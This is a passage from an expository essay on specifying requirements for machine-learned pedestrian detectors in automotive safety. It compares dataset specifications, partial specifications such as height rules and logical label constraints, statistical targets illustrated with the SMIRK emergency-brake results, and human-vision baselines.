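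If labels are the low-level requirements, all of these are errors in the requirements, and better training can't be relied on to remove them. Testing may not reveal them either. If the same annotators labelled the test set by the same rules, a detector that finds a pedestrian they missed is marked as having made a false detection. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) is a case study of how such errors arise and spread between organisations, covering six companies and four research institutes. On the dataset view, a carmaker that buys labels from another company is buying part of its specification, and the catalogue of error types that came out of the study is meant partly for reviewing suppliers.

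### A finite dataset and an endless number of inputs

Salay and Czarnecki reject the first version of the view, writing that a training set "is not an adequate substitute for a specification". The radar requirement covers every distance and speed the radar may deliver, including pairs that nobody has thought of, whereas a training set is necessarily incomplete because it covers only the images in it. It may also be unrepresentative, and even a representative set may contain few of the dangerous cases, because these tend to be rare. An engineer therefore can't argue from the training set alone that the detector will always avoid the hazard.

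The usual reply is that software testers can't try every input either, so they settle for coverage, meaning that their tests include every relevant kind of input. Salay and colleagues suggest that coverage can substitute for completeness in datasets too.

The comparison with testing holds only in part. Testers who have tried the radar function at 39 m and 41 m can skip 38 m and 42 m, because the requirement also gives the right answer for those distances and the code shows that a single comparison with 4.0 determines the result. A detector's developers have neither such a requirement nor code that shows how the result is determined. They divided the images by words such as "dusk" and "seated", and nothing guarantees that the network treats all images of seated people at dusk alike.

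The network may also rely on a property that the specification doesn't list. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. Suppose the team in the example fills its gap by filming 80 people crouching in the same dark car park. The dataset then meets the specification, but the network may have learned to recognise the car park. The team could add location to the specification, but ten locations would turn 162 combinations into 1,620, and there would always be another property to add. Salay and colleagues themselves doubt that a better training set alone can ever make the error rate acceptable when the ASIL is high, because the number of possible inputs grows so quickly with the number of properties.

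The dataset view therefore needs a reason to believe that the detector will treat new images like the similar ones it has seen. The National Academies describe this as an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get a response between their labels. They call this inherently difficult for some learning algorithms. The assumption alone extends the specification from the images in the dataset to all the others. It is also an assumption about the trained network, and many different networks may fit the same data.

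Salay and Czarnecki offer a narrower use of coverage that avoids some of these problems. They divide unknown cases into those similar enough to known cases that their labels follow automatically, and those unlike anything in the data. A team would have to argue that the cases that matter for safety very probably don't belong to the second group, and could add a detector that triggers a fallback on novel inputs in case the argument is wrong. The National Academies warn that novelty detection is never perfect either, and that nobody can check its assumptions before the system is in use.

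The objection refutes the claim that a dataset is a complete specification, but few defenders of the view make that claim. The National Academies, for example, say that a specification by data will always be incomplete. The objection does not rule out using a dataset requirements specification to set requirements for the data, which a team can write, dispute and check. Salay and Czarnecki accept it for that purpose and ask for a second document containing the strongest constraints on the detector's behaviour that the team can state for all inputs.

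## The view that partial specifications can carry part of the requirement

Salay and Czarnecki call this second document a partial specification. In it, engineers write down what they know about right answers in general instead of trying to define the right answer for every image. For example, they might write that nothing as tall as a lamp post is a pedestrian.

### What the definition allows

A partial specification is a constraint that every input and output pair must satisfy. Salay and Czarnecki write it as a precondition and a postcondition. For a function F,

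for every input I: if I satisfies *pre*, then (I, F(I)) satisfies *post*

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input, while a partial specification allows one or more. One line of the radar requirement, "If the closing speed is zero or negative, return 'no collision'," is a partial specification on its own. It determines the output for an object that is not approaching but allows any output for one that is. The other two lines make the specification complete.

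Unlike a dataset, such a constraint covers images that nobody has recorded. But it can be very easy to satisfy. If a rule only restricts when a detector may answer "yes", a detector that always answers "no" satisfies it. Salay and Czarnecki therefore ask teams to find the strongest partial specification they can, meaning the one that leaves the least for machine learning to define.

### Kinds of constraint

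A necessary condition is true of every pedestrian, so a yes-or-no pedestrian detector must output "no" for anything that fails it. Salay and Czarnecki's example is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.44 m) tall. A sufficient condition is true only of pedestrians, so the detector must output "yes" for anything that meets it. Their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. A person in a wheelchair doesn't meet this condition, so it allows either output. A condition that was both necessary and sufficient would be a complete specification.

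An invariant is a change to the input that must leave the output unchanged, so F(g(I)) = F(I), where g is the change. Salay and Czarnecki's examples include moving the content of the image one pixel to the right and changes in snow, lighting and season. Other invariants require the same output for every image very close to a given data point. An equivariant is a change to the input that must change the output in a particular way, g′, so F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). SMIRK's detector returns boxes, so if the pedestrian moves one pixel to the right, the box should too. A complete specification already implies all of these requirements, but they can add to a partial one.

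Testers can check an invariant without knowing the right answer, because they only compare two outputs. However, a detector that misses the same child in both clear weather and snow satisfies the snow invariant. The formula also needs limits, because after a thousand one-pixel shifts the pedestrian may have left the picture, yet the formula still requires a "yes". Engineers can add a precondition that the pedestrian stays in view, but they can check that precondition only on images where they know the pedestrian's location.

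Salay and Czarnecki list three looser kinds of constraint. A probabilistic constraint might state how the heights of pedestrians are distributed. It can't show that any single answer is wrong, but if a month of detections contained almost nobody under 1.4 m, the detector would probably be missing children. A pattern constraint might be an outline that every pedestrian has to fit into. A constraint from context might require a pedestrian to be within a certain distance of the road. It might also rule out figures in shop windows because they may be mannequins, but the software would then have to recognise shop windows.

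### Where developers can use them

Salay and Czarnecki name five points in development where a partial specification helps. The earliest is building the dataset. A "pedestrian" whose label implies a height of 4 m is probably a labelling mistake. Developers can also generate positive examples that meet a sufficient condition and negative examples that violate a necessary one, or use an invariant to turn a labelled summer scene into a labelled snow scene.

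Developers can next use a partial specification when they choose the type of model. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image, so it suits a task in which position shouldn't matter. Salay and Czarnecki consider this kind of built-in support the most effective way to make a model satisfy a constraint. During training, developers can add a penalty for violations to the loss function. After training, they can try to prove that the network satisfies the constraint or search for inputs that break it. Finally, a monitor in the car can check every output and trigger an intervention when one violates the specification.

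### The height rule at run time

Salay and colleagues proposed the height rule in 2017, with a limit of 9 feet, to filter out false positives. The invented detector finds 930 of 1,000 pedestrians and produces 10 false boxes. If four of these boxes surround lamp posts and tree trunks more than 8 feet tall, the filter deletes them, which raises precision from 98.9% to 99.4% and usefully makes ghost braking less likely. Recall stays at 93%, because the filter can only delete boxes and so can't help with the 70 pedestrians the detector missed.

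The filter can even cause misses. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, measured 2.72 m, which is over the 8-foot limit and just under the 9-foot one. A person on stilts may exceed both. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the rule holds with high likelihood. Measurement errors are probably a more common problem than extremely tall people. A camera records how many pixels tall an object is, and software needs the distance to convert this into metres. If it overestimates the distance to a 1.80 m pedestrian by 36%, the pedestrian appears to be 2.45 m tall and the filter deletes a correct box. SMIRK could take the distance from its radar, but a system with only a camera would have to estimate it.

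In what Salay and Czarnecki call a gated architecture, a programmed classifier first checks each object against the partial specification. If the specification determines the answer, that answer is final. Otherwise the object goes to the network, which developers could train on only these undecided cases. With only the height rule, the gate can reject tall objects but can't accept any object. The arrangement assumes that the partial specification is always reliable where it applies, so it doesn't suit a rule that holds only with high likelihood. The gate would reject the person on stilts before the network could classify them.

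Their simplex architecture reverses the order. The network classifies an object first, and when its confidence is low, a cautious programmed rule takes over and treats everything less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. Suppose the rule takes over for scores between 0.2 and 0.6, and a child 1.1 m tall gets a score of 0.35. The detector alone would miss the child, because the score is below SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, but the rule would count the child as a pedestrian. It would also count a litter bin of the same height and score as a pedestrian, which is why Salay and Czarnecki call it unrealistic to use the rule for all objects.

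So the height rule can recover some missed pedestrians as a fallback but not as a filter. A child with a score of 0.02 still goes undetected, because the network assigns high confidence to the wrong answer. A car most needs the fallback for rare inputs, but Salay and Czarnecki warn that one common measure of confidence, the distance from the classifier's decision boundary, becomes less reliable for those inputs.

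### The grounding problem

A sufficient condition would address missed pedestrians more directly. If a programmed check found legs, arms, a torso and a head in the right arrangement, the car could brake whatever the network answered. Salay and Czarnecki write the condition as a logical formula that requires the image to contain two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, with the legs, arms and torso connected. The formula doesn't require the head to be attached to anything, and it leaves out the standing posture. A reviewer can spot and correct such mistakes in a formula, but nobody can do so by reading several million weights.

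The more serious problem is grounding, which also arose with "occluded". A leg is about as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian, so the formula defines one unspecifiable concept using four others. The height rule is less affected because sensors can measure size and distance.

Salay and Czarnecki respond by widening the notion of a specification language. They argue that it need not be logic, as long as a specification describes a large set of cases, has a formally defined meaning, lets a person understand the set's boundaries, and supports automated queries. Their example is the deformable part model, an older technique for detecting pedestrians. It represents a body as a flexible wire-frame of parts, which a person can understand by looking at it and a program can compare with pixels.

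Developers still train a deformable part model partly from examples. Salay and Czarnecki accept this because the resulting model is interpretable, so engineers can inspect it. But some of its content comes from a dataset, with whatever gaps that dataset has.

### Taking the meaning of words from another model

A more recent approach takes the missing definitions from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions to score how well a picture and a text match. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) presents Conspec, a specification language whose basic statements compare how strongly two concepts are present in an image. For example, a developer can require that wheels be more strongly present than ears whenever a classifier labels an image "truck".

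They define "wheels" by writing several captions that mention wheels, using CLIP to turn each into a list of numbers, and averaging the lists. They also fit a linear map that translates the classifier's internal representation of an image into CLIP's. The strength of "wheels" in an image is the cosine similarity between the image's translated representation and the averaged captions, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Every term in the specification now has a precise definition that a program can evaluate, and nobody has to label images with concepts.

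Whether the definition is right depends on CLIP. If CLIP recognises legs poorly at night, a proof that a pedestrian detector satisfies a rule about legs does not show that the detector follows the rule for actual legs at night. Mangal and colleagues test statistically whether CLIP's ratings agree with human concepts, so their formal proofs depend on a measured agreement. CLIP's concepts, like the detector, are also learned from examples.

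In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of statement to catch errors at run time. They worked with a classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and 18 concepts such as "metallic" and "hairy". Comparing the concepts with one another gives a grid of 324 yes-or-no values for each image. They computed typical grids for correct and incorrect answers in advance, and flagged a new answer if its grid looked more like the incorrect ones. This detected ordinary misclassifications and deliberately manipulated images with about 80% accuracy.

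The monitor would be difficult to use in a car. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time and the monitor correctly judges 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 images, it flags 40 of the 50 errors and 190 of the 950 correct answers, so only about one warning in six is justified. Hu and colleagues present the method as one contribution to safety assurance among others. Their images contain no pedestrians.

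### Rules that relate labels to each other

Another way around the grounding problem is to write rules that mention only the outputs. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) does this for an existing dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Every box in the videos has some of 41 labels, which name the agent (such as "pedestrian"), its actions and its location. *ROAD-R* adds 243 constraints on which labels a box may have. Most of them rule out a pair of labels, so that a traffic light, for example, can't be red and green at once. Another rule is that whoever pushes an object is a pedestrian.

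Without constraints, 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations. The 243 constraints leave 4,985,868, or roughly one in 440,000. The constraints are a strong partial specification, but only the image can determine which of the remaining combinations is right for each box.

The researchers then trained six existing video models on the data, and over 90% of the models' predictions broke at least one constraint. Two of the constraints require every box to have an agent and every agent other than a traffic light to have a location, so a box without any labels breaks exactly two. The typical prediction also broke about two, and the share of faulty predictions rose to 99% when the researchers raised the score a label needs to count. Many of the violations may therefore come from missing labels rather than impossible combinations, although all six models sometimes labelled a traffic light as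 both red and green.

Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two remedies, adding a penalty to the loss function and correcting the outputs afterwards. The penalty did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a constraint. The correction removes all violations by design, using a solver that replaces each faulty prediction with a permitted one in about a millisecond. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell for all six models. When it took into account how reliable each model was on each label, accuracy never fell but hardly rose.

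The accuracy measure was frame mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all labels and would be 100 for a perfect model. The best model scored 30.78 without constraints and 31.81 with both remedies. With the remedies, it satisfied all 243 constraints but was still very often wrong. If a model reports a red light as both red and green, the solver may delete "red", leaving an output that the constraints permit but that is dangerous.

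Later work applies rules to what comes after perception. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) includes a driving task in which a system has to turn plain-language rules into logical constraints. One rule is that the car must stop if and only if there is a red light, a sign that requires stopping, or something in the way, such as a pedestrian. Given which of these are present, the rule determines whether the car must stop, so this part of the task has a complete specification, but the network still has to recognise the pedestrian.

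*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) makes the same separation in medicine. A model writes findings and a diagnosis from a scan, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from the findings under rules that clinicians have reviewed. This guarantees that the report is consistent, but if the model has misread the scan, the diagnosis can follow from false findings.

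### Training with a penalty for broken rules

The penalty that Giunchiglia and colleagues added to the loss function has the form

L = α · Σ (1 − t(r))

where the sum runs over all constraints r, t(r) measures how well the model's scores satisfy r on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly or at least gradually with the scores, so t replaces "true" and "false" with degrees of truth.

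Take the rule that whoever pushes an object is a pedestrian. It is equivalent to "not pushing, or a pedestrian". Suppose the model gives a box 0.8 for "pushing an object" and 0.3 for "pedestrian". The degree of "not pushing" is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Logicians have several ways to combine 0.2 and 0.3 into a degree for the whole rule:

- Gödel takes the larger value, 0.3, so the penalty is 0.7.
- Łukasiewicz adds them up to a maximum of 1, which gives 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5.
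- The product version computes 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.3) = 0.44, so the penalty is 0.56.

The model can reduce the penalty by raising its score for "pedestrian" or by lowering its score for "pushing an object". If the box shows a person pushing a pram, the second change satisfies the rule but makes the answer worse. Only the labels can train the model to make the correct change.

In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) tested how much the penalty helps when labels are scarce. On their 24 GiB graphics card, the standard way of computing the penalty could handle at most 40 of the 243 constraints, so they wrote a version that skips labels that don't appear in a given constraint and can handle all 243. They trained one of the ROAD-R models on different shares of the labelled data. The scores are again frame mean average precision.

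| Share of labelled data | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

With 20% of the labels, the Gödel penalty adds almost four points and brings the model close to its score with 50% of the labels and no penalty. With all the labels, only the Łukasiewicz version helps, by about one point. Small differences probably mean little, since the model without a penalty scored slightly lower with all the labels than with three quarters of them. The scores also come from the best round of training on the validation data, which tends to overstate a model's performance.

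Training can also apply the penalty to unlabelled images, because a rule applies to any prediction. Stoian and colleagues added unlabelled data equal to another 10% of the dataset, and switched the penalty on only after an initial period of ordinary training. The product version then scored 27.24, compared with 24.49 for the model trained on 10% of the labels without a penalty. Constraints can thus make up for some missing labels. However, the penalty improves accuracy without guaranteeing that the rules hold, so a safety engineer who wants that guarantee still has to correct the outputs.

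### Writing requirements before collecting data

In *ROAD-R*, the labels took precedence over the rules. The researchers kept only those constraints that every existing label satisfied, so they dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, which some labels broke by mistake. *Machine Learning with Requirements*, an undated manifesto by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *ROAD-R*, argues for the opposite order. They find it odd to train a model on labels known to be wrong and then correct its outputs. They want teams to write formal requirements before collecting any data, and to use them in every later stage, from labelling to deployment. An annotation tool could then offer only permitted combinations of labels. If a test reveals a problem, the team checks the requirements first, then the data.

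The problem also occurs outside images, as their medical example shows. A person's risk of developing diabetes within ten years can't be lower than the risk within five. The researchers used health records from the UK Biobank study to train separate models to predict the risk over one to ten years. For logistic regression and random forests, two fairly simple methods, about 20% of patients received predictions that broke this rule at least once. For neural networks and XGBoost, over 99% did. The rule compares numbers, so it has no grounding problem, but the predictions still broke it because nothing in the models' training enforced it.

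These examples are good evidence that accurate models can break obvious rules. They don't show that the proposed process produces safer systems, since Giunchiglia and colleagues did not compare teams that followed it with teams that didn't. Writing requirements first also makes it important to choose the right ones. The manifesto cites the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. *ROAD-R* deliberately has no rule that pedestrians cross at crossings, because people don't always do so. If a team built that rule into its detector, the detector would learn to treat a pedestrian in that position as less likely.

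### Constraints that would rule out a miss

The *ROAD-R* constraints apply to the boxes a detector produces, so they don't cover pedestrians it misses. A detector that never produced a box would satisfy all 243 constraints. To rule out misses, a constraint has to compare the output with what is on the road.

Perception contracts are one kind of partial specification. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) explains that they assume a limit on a vision component's error that is strict enough for engineers to prove the whole control loop safe. A contract for an emergency brake might state that whenever a pedestrian is within 50 m, the detector reports a position no more than 2 m from the true one. The contract is partial because it allows many slightly different positions, but it does exclude a miss. However, its precondition still uses the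 word "pedestrian", so engineers can check the contract only where they already know whether a pedestrian is present and where. A detector that misses up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, as SMIRK's requirements permit, would also break the contract regularly, so the team would have to replace "whenever" with a percentage.

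## The view that a statistical performance target is the requirement

On this view, a statistical performance target can itself be the requirement. A team building a pedestrian detector decides how often the detector has to be right and under which conditions, then measures whether it is. The team doesn't have to define a pedestrian or find rules that hold for all pedestrians. For example, "Find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m in daylight" is quick to write, and a tester can check it with labelled images.

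Unlike a partial specification, a statistical performance target never shows that a single answer is wrong. A detector that misses a child still meets the target if it finds enough other people.

Performance targets are compulsory in AMLAS, a process for building a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) for a learned component. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) ask for requirements on performance, such as accuracy, and on robustness, meaning how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. Their examples include flooded roads and failed sensors.

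### A permitted error rate for software

ISO 26262 allows for random hardware failures and requires engineers to keep their rate low, but it makes no such allowance for software. If the radar function does not report an object 39 m away that is closing at 10 m/s, it will fail the same way every time. A programmer has to find the bug, even if the function works at 99.9% of other distances.

Salay and Czarnecki point out that programmed software also has bugs, and therefore an error rate, although the standard doesn't focus on measuring it. They sort the standard's methods into those that prevent faults, those that find and repair them, and those that keep the remaining faults from causing failures. The last group, fault tolerance, is the closest the standard's software part comes to accepting errors.

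A detector's misses are repeatable, like software bugs, because the same image and the same weights produce the same wrong answer in every car. But there is no faulty line for a programmer to correct. Developers can add the image to the training data and train again, but this changes weights throughout the network and may cause new misses elsewhere. So they state the requirement as a failure rate, as they would for hardware, even though the detector doesn't fail at random. The randomness comes from which people the car meets and in what light. A miss rate of 7% therefore describes a detector on a particular mix of scenes, and it can change when the mix does, even if the detector stays the same.

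### What a target has to specify

"The detector shall be 95% accurate" is not yet a usable requirement. A team also has to settle the following:

- **The unit.** Testers can count single frames, tracks (one person followed over successive frames) or encounters (one occasion on which the car approaches somebody).
- **The conditions.** These include distance, speed, light and weather.
- **The severity of each error.** Hawkins and colleagues' example is a 40 mph sign, which is less dangerous to misread as 30 than as 70.
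- **The subgroups.** A good average can hide a high miss rate for children or wheelchair users.
- **The confidence level.** Testers only ever see a sample, so the team has to decide how sure they must be that the true rate is within the limit.

An invented target that settles all five might read: "On country roads in daylight, at up to 70 km/h, the system shall fail to recognise a pedestrian in time to stop in at most 1% of encounters, for adults, children and road workers separately, with 95% confidence." Ghost braking would need its own limit. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on one measure is likely to produce a system that meets its acceptance criteria but still behaves in unintended ways.

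### Frames and encounters

A miss rate measured per frame can be very different from one measured per pedestrian. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames and the camera records ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person for a full second is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If they are fully correlated, so that a person missed in one frame is missed in all ten, the chance is 5%.

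Some correlation between misses is likely, because successive frames show the same person in the same clothes against almost the same background. Suppose the detector never finds 1% of pedestrians and misses each of the others in 4% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The miss rate per frame is still about 5%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is now 1%, almost entirely because of the people it never finds.

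Correlation between errors in different frames makes ghost braking less likely, although it makes a failure to brake more likely. The car fails to brake only if the detector misses the person in every frame that matters, whereas a single false box may be enough to make it brake. If the false positive rate is 0.1% per frame and a litter bin stays in view for three seconds, or 30 frames, the chance of at least one false box is about 3% if the errors are independent and only 0.1% if they are fully correlated.

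A team can avoid the conversion by setting its target per encounter, but the same recordings contain far fewer encounters than frames, so a given confidence level is harder to reach.

### The SMIRK targets

Real targets are hard to find. The people interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* couldn't disclose theirs because of confidentiality, but Borg and colleagues published the full set of targets for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, along with the test results.

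The results come in two versions because SMIRK's detector has a "safety cage". The cage is mainly an autoencoder, a second network that compresses and then reconstructs the image of a detected object. The autoencoder learned to do this on training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object, and the cage rejects the detection.

All the targets apply to pedestrians on or close to the road, once the radar software estimates the time to collision at less than four seconds. The results come from the final held-out images.

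| Target | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| In 99% of five-frame sequences, no pedestrian within 80 m missed more than once | 0.13% of sequences fail | 2.3% of sequences fail |

Two more targets are that the detector must locate pedestrians up to 80 m away to within 50 cm and process at least ten images a second. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds. Four robustness requirements have no numerical performance targets of their own. Under these, the component must perform as required throughout the operational design domain, and identify pedestrians within 50 m whatever their upright pose, size or appearance.

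Even "accuracy" needs a definition. Borg and colleagues divide the number of pedestrians found by the number of all images within 80 m, including those that show only a cube or a pyramid. A perfect detector would have scored about 96.3% by this measure. Their detector alone scored 96.1%, although it found 99.9% of the pedestrians.

The five-frame target allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the safety cage, 2.3% failed, which is within the table's limit but above the one in the requirement.

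This target is also the only one that accounts for correlation between misses, which was strong in testing. Within 80 m, the detector alone missed 210 of about 152,000 pedestrians. If those misses had been independent, about 3 of the 152,395 five-frame sequences would have contained two or more misses, but the testers found 201.

### Who gets missed

Borg and colleagues also broke the results down by group. In 1,031 images, the pedestrian touched the edge of the picture while entering or leaving it. The detector alone missed 16% of these people, and the system with the cage missed 22%. The detector's 165 misses in this group equal its total for everyone within 50 m, so it seems to have missed nobody else at that range. Borg and colleagues say they expected this weakness because partly hidden people are known to be hard to detect, and they record it in their log of erroneous behaviour.

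The cage added a second cluster of misses. The final test used three new figures, a woman, a child and a male road worker. Across all distances, the cage raised the number of misses from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the road worker, whom the autoencoder apparently reconstructed badly. Borg and colleagues show that the targets hold for children, whom they call the most troublesome group, but don't show this for the road worker. If the three figures appear about equally often within 50 m, as they do in the whole set, the published counts imply that the system missed him in about 9% of frames at that range. That is above the limit of 7%, although the overall rate of 3.2% is well under it.

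In the running system, one mistaken rejection can keep the car from braking for a pedestrian during a whole encounter, because an object that the cage has rejected once stays rejected. But the car started braking in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian, including the four with the road worker.

The developers needed the cage because the detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives. Within 80 m, the cage cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. Roughly half of the 330 were pyramids. The rest were children with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been right. The cage therefore prevented about 165 genuine false alarms but lost about 2,800 detections. That might be acceptable if ghost braking is much harder for the driver to control than a missed pedestrian, but the targets set a separate limit for each error and don't specify how to weigh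 one against the other.

### Where the 93% comes from

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from AMLAS, where Hawkins and colleagues give an accuracy of "at least 0.93" as an example of a performance requirement, without deriving the figure. Borg and colleagues then "empirically validated" it for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests.

One objection to this is that the number became a requirement because the model could reach it. A feasibility analysis can show that a detector reaches 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough. If the detector had reached only 88%, a team working this way might have required 85%. Setting the requirement this way does no harm in a simulator, but it could if a carmaker followed the same procedure.

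The frame rate has a better justification, which would hold for any detector. Borg and colleagues argue that reacting faster than ten frames a second would hardly shorten the total braking distance, and at 70 km/h the car covers only 1.9 m between frames.

Feasibility matters because clients sometimes set requirements that nobody can meet. AMLAS also lets a team reconsider its requirements when the model fails them under some conditions. But if the team lowers the performance target, it has to explain why the car is still safe, perhaps because it now drives more slowly or stays off the road at night. Without such a change, the model passes only because the target is lower.

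### Human eyesight as the standard

Human performance gives teams a standard that doesn't depend on the model. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect a vision component's either. To make this testable, they had to measure the size of a change and find out how much change people tolerate.

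The settings of an image filter are a poor measure of size, because brightening a dark photo may help people while brightening a bright one hides things. Hu and colleagues instead use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing measure that estimates how good a changed image looks to people compared with the original. A VIF of 1 means perfect quality, lower values mean that the image got worse, and values above 1 mean that it got better. They define the visual change Δᵥ as

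Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

and set it to 0 if the change improves the image or if a second measure shows that people can't see it.

The researchers used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to choose eight types of image change, including frost, blur, contrast and noise. For each type, there were 1,000 pairs of original and altered photos. About 2,000 people took part online. Each photo appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant had to choose between "car" and "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photo.

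Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by Δᵥ and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, this was 0.84. A second threshold, 0.91 for frost, marks the point where people start to change their answers, whether or not those answers were right. The two thresholds can be far apart. For changes in contrast, the first was 0.77 and the second was 0.28.

For frost, the resulting requirements are:

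- As long as Δᵥ is at most 0.84, the component's accuracy on frosted images shall be no lower than on the originals.
- As long as Δᵥ is at most 0.91, the component shall keep its original answer at least as often as it does after the very smallest changes.

The second requirement is an invariant stated as a rate, so testers can check it without labels.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 pretrained image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. On small, blurry images, the classifiers lost between about 0.8 and 8 percentage points of accuracy. On sharper photos, they lost only about 0.1 to 0.5 points, and some classifiers' predictions stayed the same slightly more often than the second requirement specifies.

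The conclusion about the sharper photos is harsher than the evidence supports. ResNet50, a widely used network, dropped from about 99.5% to 99.1% when the researchers added noise. Given the uncertainty they report for that comparison, it could have passed only by scoring a full percentage point higher on the noisy photos than on the clean ones, which is impossible when the clean score is already 99.5%. ResNet50 failed partly because a test needs a lot of data when accuracy is that high.

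The requirement itself has a bigger gap, because it compares the component with its own performance on clear images. In a small worked example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier satisfies the first requirement even though it classifies only a third of the original images and a third of the brightened ones correctly. The experiments with people determine how far conditions may deteriorate before a component is allowed to get worse, but not how good it has to be to begin with. A team would need an absolute standard for that, such as one that Hawkins and colleagues sketch for cancer screening, where the required rates of true and false positives take account of what human experts achieve and how closely someone checks the system's output.

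The thresholds also don't carry over to a pedestrian detector. They come from still photos of cars and other things, and they depend on the kind of image. For frost, the first threshold fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on the small, blurry images. A team building an emergency brake would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera and decide how long people may look at them. Hu and colleagues used 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with machines fair, but a driver usually sees a person for longer and in motion, and would probably tolerate more frost. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) warn more generally in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such comparisons.

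Human eyesight may be too low a standard. The requirement doesn't cover conditions beyond the threshold where people can no longer see well enough, so a detector is allowed to fail in fog or darkness as soon as people do, which is when a driver most needs help.

### Working back from an acceptable risk

A team can also start from the harm it is willing to accept. Hawkins and colleagues list possible sources of such a criterion, including the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the judgement of experts and users.

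In an example with invented figures, the team uses accident data for cars with existing emergency brakes to set a limit of one unbraked collision with a pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving. A driver lets such a collision become imminent once per 100,000 hours. To meet the limit, the brake must fail in no more than 1 in 100 of these encounters. Engineers can dispute the first two figures, but neither depends on what the detector can do.

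The next step is to convert the accepted failure rate, 1% of encounters, into a miss rate per frame. SMIRK starts looking for a stationary pedestrian about 78 m away at 70 km/h, and the car needs about 21 m to stop. The car covers the remaining 57 m in almost three seconds, or 29 frames. Whether SMIRK's limit of 7% missed frames is safe depends on how the misses cluster. If they were independent, a detector at that limit would practically never miss all 29 frames, so the limit would be much stricter than necessary. If they were fully correlated, the car would fail to brake in 7% of encounters, seven times the rate the team accepted.

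Whether a detection rate is high enough also depends on the scene. In one of SMIRK's system tests, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards the car, which was approaching at 16 m/s. The system recognised the pedestrian in the first possible frame, but the car still hit them at 15.99 m/s, so no detection rate would have been high enough in that scene.

Simulation can handle these complications. Hawkins and colleagues suggest building a system that meets the proposed requirements and testing it in simulated scenarios. For SMIRK, engineers could replace the detector with a program that is given the pedestrian's true position and reports it in all but 7% of frames, with the misses in runs as long as those the testers observed. If the car hit too many people, the target would be too lax, however well the real detector performed. Borg and colleagues ran their scenarios with the real detector,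 which recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25. Those tests show that this detector was good enough for those scenes, but not whether one that only just met its targets would have been.

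## The view that safety should be specified at the level of the whole system

If the team uses a simulation of the whole car to decide whether a miss rate is acceptable, it could drop the miss rate and set its requirement on the car instead. A false negative causes harm only through what the car then does, such as failing to brake. "The car shall not hit people" is a clear requirement even though nobody can define a person in pixels, because investigators can establish that a car hit somebody without looking at camera footage.

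In the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) treats every model as an unreliable component and asks how to build a safe system from it. The chapter *Safety* borrows an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve can make even a thin-walled tank safe. By this reasoning, a team that only works on its detector's recall may make that component more reliable without necessarily making the system safer.

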